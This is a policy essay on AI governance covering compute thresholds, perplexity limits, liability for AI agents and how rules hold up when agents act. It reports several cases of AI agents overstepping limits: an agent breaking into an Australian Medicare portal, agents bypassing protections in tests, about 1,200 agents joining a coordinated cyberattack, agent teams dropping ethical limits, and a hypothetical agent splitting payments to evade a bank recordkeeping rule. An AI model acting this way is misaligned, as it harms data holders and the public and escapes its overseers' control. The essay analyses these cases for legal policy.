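Developers first pretrain a model to predict enormous amounts of text, then improve it in other ways, such as using reinforcement learning, letting it reason longer before it answers, or giving it tools. Davidson and colleagues (2023) found in *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* that most of the improvements they surveyed helped as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would. Improvements that required further training typically cost less than 1% of the original training.

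Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, then uses 1% more compute to improve it as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would. The model performs as if its training had taken 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, which is above California's threshold, but the developer has used only 3.03 × 10²⁵.

California's definition counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training. The EU also counts work done before release to improve a model, such as generating artificial training data. Counting these later stages helps as developers spend more on them. But neither law counts the computing power a model uses on longer reasoning once customers have it, and giving a model a web browser requires no training.

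Better algorithms cause a similar problem, even during pretraining. If they become three times as efficient each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. Legislators could lower the threshold to keep up, but then it would also cover many harmless models whose developers happened to use a lot of compute.

In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model that performed about as well on many tests as leading American models from earlier that year, although its training took only about a third of the computation set as the EU's threshold. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of text), using 37 billion of the model's parameters for each one. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the total was roughly 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

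### Regulating the developer instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan take these problems as a reason to regulate large AI developers as companies. Their argument for entity-based regulation has roughly four premises:

1. The most serious new risks come from the few companies that build the most advanced models, which costs a great deal of money.
2. Those risks depend heavily on how the whole company behaves, including how it protects its models from theft, supervises its staff and uses new models internally.
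3. Training compute is an unreliable way to pick out dangerous models, and changes in training methods are making it worse.
4. Rules about particular uses put much of the burden on the many businesses that use AI, and do little about dangers that arise during development.

They conclude that the law should apply to companies above a certain size, measured for example by annual spending on AI research and development. The law could then cover everything relevant that such a company does, and officials would not have to decide when a much-updated model counts as a new one.

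OpenAI's experience in August supports the emphasis on company behaviour. The danger OpenAI described came from training and testing an unreleased model, and it responded by securing its research systems. Anthropic can meet its research threshold without any single model crossing it, so that threshold is also easier to understand as a fact about a company. A rule that covered only released models would have missed both cases.

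The claim that serious risks come from a few rich companies has weaker support. DeepSeek reported that the final training run for V3 cost under $6 million, not counting earlier research, staff or the purchase of chips. A small company can also train its model on the answers of a larger company's model, which saves much of the original expense. Supporters of entity-based regulation can reply that a dangerous ability usually appears first at one of the biggest spenders, where regulators have the best chance of studying it. That makes the rule useful as an early warning, but it doesn't protect against a smaller company that develops the same ability a year later.

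Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, creates another gap, because anyone with enough computing power can then run a copy and try to remove its safeguards. The developer can't fix or recall the copies. An entity-based rule could require a large developer to test a model before publishing it, but wouldn't cover the thousands of people who download it. A rule about the dangerous activity would work better for them, such as requiring laboratories that make DNA to screen every order, whether a person or an AI agent places it.

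California uses revenue to decide which developers count as "large", so a laboratory that has raised $3 billion from investors but sells nothing could train the world's most capable model without qualifying. A test based on research spending would include it. The gap is only partial, because California's basic duties, such as reporting serious safety incidents, apply to frontier developers of any size.

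Entity-based regulation is a good way to govern how large developers work, but it is a poor substitute for thresholds triggered by dangerous abilities in any model.

### Perplexity as a speed limit

In late November 2026, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would rise over time, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggested using perplexity, which might replace compute as a measure of capability. The suggestion came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

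Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For each token in a passage, the model gives a probability to the token that actually comes next. If there are N tokens and the model gives them probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

For example, if a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A lower score is better, so a limit on ability would set a minimum perplexity and require further safeguards for any model that scores below it.

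A capability score has an advantage over training compute because it measures the results of training rather than the inputs, so it reflects improvements in algorithms. It also changes smoothly, whereas a model may go from failing a practical test to passing it within a single generation.

However, no perplexity score obviously corresponds to human ability. Shlegeris and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction*, found that people were worse at predicting the next token than even fairly small models of the time. Those models could not come close to doing most people's jobs. To set a limit, companies would first have to work out which scores correspond to which practical abilities, and that would bring back many of the difficulties of testing.

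Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. He also thought companies could easily game it, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

Kaplan's objection about reinforcement learning is the most serious. Developers could stop improving a model's predictions just short of the limit and then use reinforcement learning to train it to complete long tasks. It would become a much more capable agent while its score for predicting ordinary text stayed the same or got worse. The limit could also shift effort towards this kind of training, which has its own risks because models sometimes find ways to earn rewards without doing what their developers wanted.

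The companies would also need to agree on which text to test models on. OpenAI has published scores based on its own code. Other companies probably haven't trained on that code, but outsiders can't inspect it. A public text would be easier to check, but developers could train on it, or avoid similar material if they wanted a worse score. An independent body could keep a secret collection of text and test every company's models on it, if the companies gave it access to their unreleased models.

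On the same day that Altman and Brockman made their proposal, Anthropic's chief executive called for legislation with five elements in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). These include outside evaluators working inside AI companies and "speed limits" to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. The speed limits fit Anthropic's research threshold, which is based on how fast abilities grow. OpenAI's proposal instead sets a level of ability above which a company must show that its safeguards are good enough.

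Perplexity could still be useful as a warning sign. If a model's score improved much faster than expected, an evaluator would have good reason to test the model more thoroughly before the company trained it further. But the evaluator would have to test agents separately, because connecting a model to a bank account gives it new powers without changing its perplexity.

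## Who answers when software performs the function

The safety rules for powerful models apply to the developer, which can change its practices and pay a fine. When an agent harms someone, it is often less clear whether the developer, the deployer or the user should be held responsible. The agent has no money to pay damages, and a function-based rule can cover what it did without settling which of the three has to pay.

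The law could assign responsibility in four main ways. It could hold the companies and people behind an agent responsible for whatever it does, or divide responsibility among them according to how much they left to the agent. It could instead impose duties on the agent, or create a new kind of company for agents to run.

### Holding the business responsible

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, holds a business responsible for its AI agent "in the same way you are responsible for what an employee does", even if another company built the agent (*Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, 2026). A shop whose agent keeps refusing refunds customers are entitled to could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

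Personal agents work for consumers, so the person using the software is now the one consumer law is meant to protect. The CMA and the regulators for finance, data protection and communications work together through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). On October 30 they published *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), a joint statement on how existing law applies to personal agents. On November 16 the DRCF (2026) sent ministers a letter about what the regulators expect from companies that launch these agents, but neither document changed the law.

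Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in Britain eight days later. The CMA (2026) said the terms for such products "should not contain surprises for the consumer about where responsibility lies". Meta had already made its terms fairer after talks with the CMA.

In the United States, Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI. Idaho's law lists AI alongside animals, the environment and inanimate objects. These laws rule out the AI itself as a defendant but don't settle who is liable instead. Since January 1, 2026, California law has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or that someone else was at fault.

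The best argument for this approach is that a company can't reduce its responsibilities by replacing staff with software. Courts also don't have to decide what an agent is. The British data protection regulator made a similar point in October, after asking OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and a government institute about agents that had reportedly bypassed protections during tests. In *AI agents*, Neely (2026) quotes one of the regulator's directors as saying that autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". The regulator also acknowledged that the way developers currently train models makes it technically difficult to comply with data protection law.

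The main objection is that the business easiest to find may have had little control over what went wrong. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from the European think tank Interface, calls this the "many hands" problem. A bakery has little power to negotiate with the software firm that supplies its agent, so the firm's terms may stop the bakery from recovering any compensation it pays a customer. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) likewise finds that the gaps in liability are greatest for model developers.

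Holding a business responsible as if its AI agent were an employee also works less well outside consumer law. A negligence claim usually fails if the business took reasonable care. An employer can be liable for an employee's negligence without being careless itself, but only because the employee broke a legal duty, and software has no legal duties.

### How driving law replaced the driver

Lawmakers have already had to deal with software taking over driving from people. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic required every moving vehicle to have a driver, and most traffic offences were written to apply to that driver. Countries amended the convention in 2022 so that an approved automated driving system could satisfy the requirement.

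Keeping a human nominally in charge can put the blame on the person with the least influence over the software. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The software failed to classify her correctly, and the backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez, wasn't watching the road. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

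In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped an empty Waymo taxi after an illegal U-turn but couldn't issue a ticket because it had no driver. Since July 1, 2026, California police have been able to send the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" instead. The manufacturer must pass the notice to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which controls its permit to operate. The notice doesn't carry a fine of its own, but a traffic fine would mean little to a large company. A regulator that sees the same illegal turn in twenty notices can demand a software update that corrects every car in the fleet.

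Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further by dividing up the driver's duties. Before a car may drive itself on the road, the government must authorise it, and a company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, must take responsibility for how it drives. The Act calls this company the "authorised self-driving entity". A person who sits in the driver's seat while the car drives itself is the "user-in-charge". This person can't be convicted of offences that arise from how the car drives, such as speeding, but must still be fit to drive and make sure the car is insured. If the car signals the user-in-charge to take over, the immunity ends when the time allowed runs out. On journeys without a user-in-charge, a licensed operator must oversee the car.

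If a self-driving car speeds, the Act lets regulators fine the manufacturer or developer, order it to fix the problem, or suspend or withdraw its authorisation. The Act doesn't convict the company of speeding, although Interface describes the company as directly liable for driving offences. It reserves criminal penalties for matters such as withholding safety information or giving false safety information. These regulatory powers suit software better than offences written for drivers, because the regulator can respond to a pattern of driving without having to establish intent.

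Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer compensates the victim if an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, so the victim doesn't have to investigate the software. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer.

Britain's 2018 insurance rules have been in force since 2021, and the government plans to bring the main parts of the 2024 Act into force in the second half of 2027. It planned to start earlier, in spring 2026, with permits for pilot driverless taxi and bus services. California has already reassigned some duties to manufacturers. Britain's scheme is more complete, but it is not yet clear whether it will work.

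### Grading duties by autonomy

Interface proposes applying the lesson of driving law to AI agents, so that responsibility moves from the user to the developers as the user loses control. Its five levels of autonomy are based on how broad an agent's tasks are, who decides when and how it acts, and which tools and websites it can reach. At the lower levels, the agent does narrow tasks under close supervision, and the user is mostly liable. At level 5, it pursues open-ended goals with very little human involvement, and the developers carry more of the liability.

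The brief uses "developer" for everyone who builds the model or the software around it, and would often make them jointly responsible, so a victim wouldn't have to prove which of them caused the problem. At level 5, courts or lawmakers might impose strict liability, under which a developer would have to pay even if it had taken reasonable care.

Grading duties in this way assigns them to whoever can prevent the harm. If the bakery's owner approves every order, she can reasonably answer for one she should have questioned, but the software firm's safeguards matter much more when the agent works through the night on a goal she set a month ago. Developers would also have a reason to add approval steps, which could keep an agent at a lower level.

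The user's liability shouldn't simply fall as the agent's autonomy rises, or users could protect themselves by paying less attention. Interface recognises this danger and would keep users responsible for choosing an agent carefully. Driving law has a better safeguard, because a regulator must approve the car before the person inside may stop watching the road. Nobody approves AI agents in this way. The 2018 Act also denies compensation to a person in charge of a car if the accident was wholly due to their negligence in letting it drive itself when that wasn't appropriate.

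The levels are also hard to apply. According to the brief's summary, responsibility begins to shift at level 3, but according to a later passage, it stays with users up to and including level 3. A real agent also may not fit a single level. The bakery's agent might ask before spending money but answer emails without asking, and its owner could change either setting at any time. After an accident, each side would argue for the level that favored its case.

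Grading each action would be more practical than grading the whole agent. A log can show whether someone approved a particular payment, how long they had to consider it and what the screen displayed. Someone who presses an "approve" button without understanding what it does may, like the backup driver in Arizona, have only nominal control. With this evidence, a developer could not escape liability by adding such a button.

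### Duties without rights

The proposals so far all ultimately place a duty on a human or a company. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, would also place duties on agents, without giving them rights. An agent would count as a "legal actor", a status short of legal personhood, and its designers would have to make it obey the law.

The main risk the article describes is "AI henchmen", agents that serve their principals loyally and obey the law only when that helps the principal. It compares them to a drug smuggler who drives within the speed limit to avoid attention. Making the principal liable for an agent's offences gives a henchman a reason to avoid only the offences that investigators could trace. The problem is worse in government, where legal immunities often protect both officials and the state from lawsuits. An agent built only for loyalty would also carry out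 illegal orders that a human official might refuse.

Older proposals for law-abiding software relied on programmers to translate each law into code. *Law-Following AI* argues that this is no longer necessary because models can read laws and reason about them. In high-stakes settings such as government, anyone who wanted to deploy an agent might first have to show that it follows the law. The agent wouldn't need to obey every minor regulation perfectly, and it could take some legal risks, as people do when the law is unclear. The article leaves open which laws agents should have to follow.

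*Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (O'Keefe, 2025) considers an easier alternative to giving agents actual duties, which O'Keefe calls the "fictive" approach. A court could say that an agent broke the law if a human who did the same thing would have broken it. This doesn't require a new legal category, and lawyers already reason similarly about people with immunity. The King can't be prosecuted in England, but a lawyer can still explain which of his actions would be crimes if he didn't have immunity.

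O'Keefe nevertheless prefers actual duties, mainly because agents may act in ways that no human could. Suppose 500 copies of an agent each send one polite message to the same person within an hour. A court using the fictive approach would have to imagine either one person who sent 500 messages, which might be harassment, or 500 strangers who sent one each. The court would also struggle to apply a law written only for AI, such as a ban on agents erasing their own logs, because a human couldn't break that law.

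These are real difficulties, but actual duties alone don't solve the first, because courts would still have to decide which copies count as a single actor. O'Keefe claims only that courts would find it easier to develop such a doctrine if they could discuss AI systems directly.

O'Keefe also argues that if agents had actual duties to break, courts could hold their principals liable as they do employers. O'Keefe concedes that courts could use the fictive approach here too.

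The main objection to placing legal duties on software is that it gives the authorities no one new to penalise. If an agent disobeys, they still have to pursue its developer or deployer. Lawmakers could get much the same result by requiring companies to build agents that refuse certain acts, without saying that the agents themselves have duties. The duty would then be a product standard, like those for car brakes. That standard is the most valuable part of the proposal, especially where the agent's principal is a government with little to fear from a lawsuit.

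### A company for agents to run

A new legal entity, such as Arbel, Goldstein and Salib's "algorithmic corporation", or "A-corp", would give the law something to penalise. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, their post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, explains how an A-corp would work.

The government would give each A-corp a secure digital key to identify its agents and control its assets. An agent that held the key could hire other models or copy itself. A reckless helper might lose the company's money and computing power, so the agent would have a reason to share its permissions sparingly. A-corps that managed permissions badly would eventually run out of resources. The public could also find out who owned each company.

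The paper compares an agent to a Walmart employee who goes rogue. The law often holds the employee liable rather than the shareholders, because the employee knows what they are planning and can stop. The paper predicts that the threat of losing resources will restrain an agent in the same way, but experiments so far have provided little support for this.

On May 29, 2026, Argentina's government sent Congress a bill to create "Automated Companies" run by AI agents. These companies would have to include the word "Automatizada" in their names and answer with their own assets for any harm their agents caused. Arbel and colleagues approve of that rule but criticise the bill for leaving out registries, keys and disclosure of owners, without which a victim may not know which company to sue. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has attacked the idea, warning that corporate personhood would give AI a master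 key to financial, economic and political systems. Arbel and colleagues reply that agents are entering those systems anyway and that they had better do so under registered names.

Registration doesn't remove the danger that an A-corp would shield its owners. When the European Parliament suggested in 2017 that regulators consider a form of "electronic personhood" for advanced robots, more than 150 experts objected in an open letter, partly because manufacturers might use it to avoid liability. Limited liability makes the concern concrete. Suppose an owner puts $5,000 into an A-corp and lets its agent try a strategy with a 95% chance of earning $20,000 and a 5% chance of causing $1 million of damage. If it goes wrong, the owner loses only the $5,000. The expected results are:

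- for the owner, 0.95 × $20,000 − 0.05 × $5,000 = a gain of $18,750; and
- for everyone together, 0.95 × $20,000 − 0.05 × $1,000,000 = a loss of $31,000.

Ordinary companies create the same problem, but an owner could set up a separate A-corp for every risky task, with no staff to object. The legislation that Arbel and colleagues list in the blog post includes a public registry, compulsory registration in fields such as finance and healthcare, and some identity checks, but no minimum capital or compulsory insurance. Without insurance, a victim could identify the responsible A-corp, but it probably couldn't pay. Insurance would help a great deal, as it does with cars, because victims could recover their losses and insurers would charge more for dangerous agents.

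An A-corp would at least have named human owners, unlike the memberless company that Shawn Bayern thinks American law already allows.

### The Medicare portal

An incident in Australia shows that liability depends on the offence as well as the defendant. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models. On June 19, after failing to get non-public data from a national health institute, it broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, a government agency, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later told the agency that the model had found a way to make the server carry out its instructions without a password, and had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the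 agent had reached patients' records.

Australia's Criminal Code makes it an offence to cause unauthorised access to restricted data, punishable by up to two years in prison. A person "causes" access if their conduct substantially contributes to it, and OpenAI's staff may have done that by running the agent. But prosecutors must also prove that the person intended to cause the access and knew it was unauthorised, so carelessness isn't enough. An employee who only asked for research on medical spending had no such intention. The more serious computer offences also depend on what a person intended or knew. Defence lawyers could also argue that the data wasn't "restricted" because the agent got in through a public page, although prosecutors could answer that the page was never meant to give visitors control of the server.

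A company can also commit these offences, because the Code attributes to it what its employees, agents and officers do in the course of their work. Prosecutors can show that the company authorised or permitted an offence by proving, for example, that it failed to maintain a culture that required compliance with the law. They could argue that running an AI agent without the usual safeguards was evidence of this failure. But they would still need to connect the failure to unauthorised access by someone whose acts count as the company's, and the Code was written with human employees and agents in mind.

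Holding the business responsible makes OpenAI the obvious defendant, because it was the developer, deployer and principal. This works well for civil claims and regulatory fines that don't depend on intent, but it doesn't establish the intent that the criminal offence requires. Grading duties by autonomy would add little, since there was no separate user to share the liability, but it might justify a higher standard of care for an agent with so much freedom.

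A duty on agents to follow the law would have helped only if it covered internal research models as well as those in public use. An A-corp would probably have made things worse. The agent wouldn't have shown its key while breaking in, and Australia might have had a claim against a company with few assets instead of against OpenAI.

None of these approaches can start until somebody discovers what happened. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after reviewing billions of test and training runs, but didn't email Services Australia until September 10, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff first saw it about a day and a half later.

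In November the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes one, to consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The government also plans an AI safety regulator, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026).

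The review also recommended looking at options for a "failure to prevent" offence. Australia has had one for foreign bribery since September 2024. A company commits it if an associate, such as an employee or contractor, bribes a foreign official for the company's benefit, unless the company had adequate procedures to prevent this. Prosecutors don't have to prove that anyone in charge knew about the bribe. A similar offence would suit the Medicare case, because the court would focus on OpenAI's safeguards rather than on what its staff intended.

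The bribery offence still requires a bribe by a person, however, and an agent can't commit the underlying crime of unauthorised access. Lawmakers could give agents actual duties, as O'Keefe recommends, or refer to conduct that would be a crime if a person had done it. Under the second option, courts would have to decide what a hypothetical person in the agent's position would have known. Defining the offence by its result would be simpler. A company would be liable if software it ran entered a protected computer without permission, unless the company could show that it had taken adequate precautions.

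## Which rules keep working as agents act independently

Rewriting an offence to cover software, as Australia is considering, can take years, and agents may have changed again by the time the new law takes effect. It therefore helps to know which rules can stay as they are.

A rule is robust to a change in the actors it governs if, without being reworded, it serves its purpose about as well after the change as before. It must still cover the conduct that worried its drafters, leave other conduct alone, and bind someone who is able to obey it. A rule can be robust to one change but not another, and anyone judging its robustness must first decide what the rule is for.

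Robust rules aren't always easy to enforce. A ban on manipulating share prices fits any trader, human or not, but manipulation is hard to prove. Conversely, a bank's computer can apply a $3,000 threshold perfectly for decades while criminals learn to stay just below it.

A robust rule can still be unfair. Wells Fargo's terms treat whatever an outside agent does as the customer's own act. If their purpose is to protect the bank from losses, they should work for almost any agent, but a customer may still find them unfair if a criminal tricks the agent.

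### Five rules and six changes

Agents can change the actors a rule assumes in at least six ways. Software may take over a human's job. It may pass some of the work to other agents. Somebody may split one task among many agents. A company may relabel its product. An agent's abilities may grow after lawmakers write the rule. The authorities may be unable to reach any principal.

In the table, "yes" means the rule still mostly serves its purpose, "partly" means it works in some common cases and fails in others, and "no" means it mostly fails. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements. The first three rules are American, the licensing rule is British, and the capability thresholds come from AI companies' safety policies.

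| Change | Customer identification | Electronic-agent contracts | Payment authorisation | Activity licensing | Capability thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software replaces the human | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| An agent delegates to other agents | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| A task is split among many agents | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| A product is relabelled | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
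| Ability grows after the rule is written | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| No principal can be reached | Partly | No | No | No | Partly |

The customer identification rule depends on category more than the other four rules do, but it works better than licensing when nobody can find an agent's principal. It binds the bank, which the authorities can always find, and the bank can't open an account without identifying a person. A licensing rule binds whoever carries on the activity, so there is nobody to penalise if that is a program with no owner. Capability thresholds have a similar advantage to customer identification because they bind the developer before anyone uses the model.

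Neither rule covers every case. A developer can't recall a model whose weights it has published, and an agent with its own crypto wallet doesn't need a bank. On October 5, FinCEN (2026) withdrew a proposal that would have required financial firms to keep records and verify identities for certain transactions involving such wallets.

Every change makes payment authorisation rules harder to apply. Suppose Ana's shopping agent passes her bank password to another company's agent, which then overspends. Ana generally bears the loss if she "furnished" the password to whoever made the payment, but it isn't clear whether she furnished it to a company she has never heard of. A clause in the bank's contract that labels every agent's payment "authorised" may bind the bakery but not Ana.

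Capability thresholds are meant to deal with growing abilities, but they only partly keep working as agents act independently. Other firms can add tools to a model after its developer has tested it, and companies sometimes revise a threshold as their models approach it. Thresholds are least effective when many agents share the work, because each agent's part may look harmless. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that individually acceptable help can remove the one bottleneck holding back a harmful project.

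Testing a single agent may also reveal little about how a team will behave. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave single agents and teams running on the same model 12 tasks in which business goals conflicted with ethical ones. The teams did better on the business goals but followed the developer's published standards of behaviour less closely. With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on a seven-point ethics scale, and 2.27 points higher after the researchers removed cases where an AI had refused the task. Agents working on a narrow part of a task tended to drop the ethical limits that applied to the whole task. When some agents refused to take part, the others stopped emailing them and carried on.

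*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) describes an incident in which one agent opened an unauthorised message board that about 1,200 agents eventually used. Around 90% of the agents active on the board took part in a coordinated cyberattack, although they recognised it was outside their task. The behaviour spread through messages in a way the paper compares to an infection.

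### Fifty transfers of $2,900

Suppose a company wants to send $145,000 to a supplier, and fifty agents working for it each wire $2,900 from its accounts at one American bank. No transfer reaches $3,000, the level at which the bank must keep certain records.

eCFR's *Records to be made and retained by banks* lists what the bank must record for "a funds transfer in the amount of $3,000 or more". The list includes the sender's name and address, the amount, the date, the recipient's bank and any details of the recipient that came with the order. Under a companion requirement, the Travel Rule, the bank must send much of this information on to the next bank. FinCEN's *Funds “Travel” Regulations* (2010) gives the purpose as letting the authorities quickly find out where money came from and who received it.

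Whether the rule applies depends on the type of payment as well as the amount. FFIEC's *Funds Transfers Recordkeeping* notes that the rule exempts payments through an automated clearing house, the kind of system that handles many payrolls and bills. A company that paid the whole $145,000 that way wouldn't trigger the rule. The rule generally covers wire transfers between businesses.

The bank probably doesn't have to add the fifty wires together, because the regulation has no clause requiring this. Regulators have written such clauses for cash transactions. When a customer uses cash to buy several instruments such as cashier's checks at the same time, and the total is $3,000 or more, the purchases "shall be treated as one purchase", according to the text on BankersOnline. Banks must also report cash transactions by or for one person that total more than $10,000 in a business day, as FinCEN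 (2025) explains.

The bank must still keep statements showing every transaction on an account, and records of most debits above $100. But investigators may lose details of the recipient, and the bank doesn't have to send the information to the next bank with the payment.

Splitting a transaction to avoid such a rule can be a crime. *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* (31 U.S.C. § 5324) forbids any "person" from structuring a transaction, or helping to structure one, "for the purpose of evading" certain requirements. The offence usually involves cash, and the definition of structuring in eCFR covers only cash transactions, but the statute also applies to evading record-keeping rules issued under section 21 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act. eCFR's *General Provisions* lists that section among the legal authorities for the Treasury's anti-money-laundering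 regulations. The statute therefore probably covers the $3,000 rule, although a defendant could argue that the heading of the relevant subsection mentions only "coin and currency".

A prosecutor would then have to show that some person meant to evade the rule. Suppose the company's owner typed, "Keep every transfer under $3,000 so that the bank doesn't record it." The owner had the required purpose, and it makes no difference that software sent the money. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the offence is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in twelve months, a total that these transfers would exceed.

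Now suppose the owner, who has never heard of the rule, typed only "Send the supplier $145,000 and avoid delays." The agent finds that smaller transfers need fewer details, so it launches fifty helpers to split the payment. Probably nobody has committed the offence, because it requires a person whose purpose is to evade the rule. The agent planned the evasion but isn't a person, and the owner had no such purpose. Anyone who helps must also have that purpose, so the software firm isn't a better target. The bank's records are still just as incomplete as in the first case, and a human bookkeeper who made the same plan could go to prison even if the owner knew nothing about it.

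The duty to report suspicious activity is more robust. Under eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, a bank must file a report if a transaction "involves or aggregates at least $5,000" and the bank has reason to suspect that it is "designed to evade" anti-money-laundering requirements. Just two of the transfers total $5,800. The regulation doesn't require the designer to be a person, so a plan made by software could count. But if the fifty agents used fifty different banks, each bank would see only one $2,900 transfer, which is below the threshold.

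Lowering the threshold wouldn't help much. The cross-border plan that FinCEN dropped in November would have cut it to $250 for some transfers, according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026). Someone who split $145,000 into payments of no more than $249 would need 583 of them. Preparing them would take a person days, but software could do it in minutes.

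### When many agents make the same mistake

Somebody or something planned the fifty transfers, but agents can also cause harm together without any plan, even when each does its own job reasonably well. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, are particularly concerned about situations where agents that act rationally for their own principals leave everyone worse off.

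In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem among simulated share traders. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios that varied in the recent trend, volatility, analysts' opinions and the gap between a share's price and its true value. They then set aside the part of each model's trading that the gap explained and compared what remained. These leftover habits tend to cancel out in a large market if they differ from one trader to another, but not if traders share them.

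For N traders, the variance of the average leftover habit is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²,

where σ² is the variance for a single trader and ρ is the average correlation between traders. The first part shrinks as traders join the market, but the second stays the same. In the experiment, σ² was 0.021 and ρσ² was 0.010. With fifty traders, the formula gives about 0.0102. If the traders were independent, the figure would be about 0.0004, so the shared habits leave roughly 24 times as much variance.

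More capable models behaved more similarly, whether or not the same company made them. The researchers compared only 21 pairs of models, but if the pattern holds, regulators can't solve the problem just by making traders use different suppliers.

In the next part of the study, AI traders gradually replaced random traders in a market for one share. Over 100 rounds, the share's true value rose from 100 to 120 and then fell to 90. When the AI traders had accurate information, the price stayed closer to the true value as their numbers grew. The researchers then gave every trader eight comments per round claiming that its information overstated the share's value by 25–30%. In a market made up entirely of AI traders, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times the error with random traders alone. Only 42% of the orders from Claude Sonnet 4.6 pushed the price in the right direction.

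This was a very simple market, and the researchers ran each version of the misinformation test only three times. The comments also told traders to use the lower estimate, so the models may partly have been following instructions. Even so, the experiment shows how a market can go wrong through ordinary buying and selling. US exchanges' trading pauses suit this problem better than limits on each customer's orders, because the pauses are triggered by the combined effect of all customers' orders. Ross and colleagues also want regulators to measure how similarly the models in a market behave, as well as testing each one.

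### Combining function and category

A mixed design can deal with several of these problems. A function triggers the rule, a person or company has to comply with it, and category serves only as evidence. Under the suspicious-activity rule, for example, a suspicious transaction triggers a duty that the bank has to carry out. The bank's knowledge of the customer is part of the evidence, since one ground for suspicion is that the transaction isn't "the sort in which the particular customer would normally be expected to engage".

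Lawmakers could repair the $3,000 rule in the same way. A bank would have to keep the full records whenever wires sent by or for one customer to the same recipient totalled $3,000 or more in a day. The bank's identification file would show that all fifty agents worked for one customer. Their transfers would count as a single payment of $145,000, and the bank wouldn't need to know whether anyone had meant to evade the rule.

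The main argument for this design is that a function-based trigger still applies when software replaces a person or a company renames its product, while the person or company the rule addresses can pay a penalty and change its practices. The evidence can also change without a new law, so banks could switch to signed mandates or a public register of agents if those became more reliable than today's checks.

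The design still needs an addressee in the right place. A daily total at one bank wouldn't catch fifty transfers from fifty banks.

Mixed rules can also be vague. For example, the definition in the eCFR says that whether somebody is a money transmitter is "a matter of facts and circumstances". It makes exceptions, such as for a company that only provides network access to a transmitter. But a developer whose agent moves customers' money may have to pay a lawyer to find out whether the developer needs to register.

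Rules based on suspicion leave a lot to a bank's discretion. In October 2025, FinCEN and the banking regulators said that transactions near the $10,000 cash threshold aren't enough on their own to require a suspicious activity report. Banks can't tell customers about these reports, so a business whose agent keeps attracting suspicion may never learn what to change.

Monitoring is expensive and intrusive because the bank has to watch honest customers too. It is also slow, since a bank has 30 days to file a report after detecting suspicious facts, or up to 60 if it can't identify a suspect. Agents could move the $145,000 in minutes, so the report is more likely to help investigators afterwards than to stop the transfers.

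Monitoring for evasion also burdens harmless users. A restaurant chain's agent that pays fifty farms $2,900 each for eggs can look much like an agent evading the rule. Suppose 10,000 businesses use agents to make many small payments, and 20 of them are evading the rule. If a monitoring system flags 90% of the evaders and 2% of the others, it will flag 18 evaders and about 200 honest businesses, so roughly eleven of every twelve flags will be mistakes.

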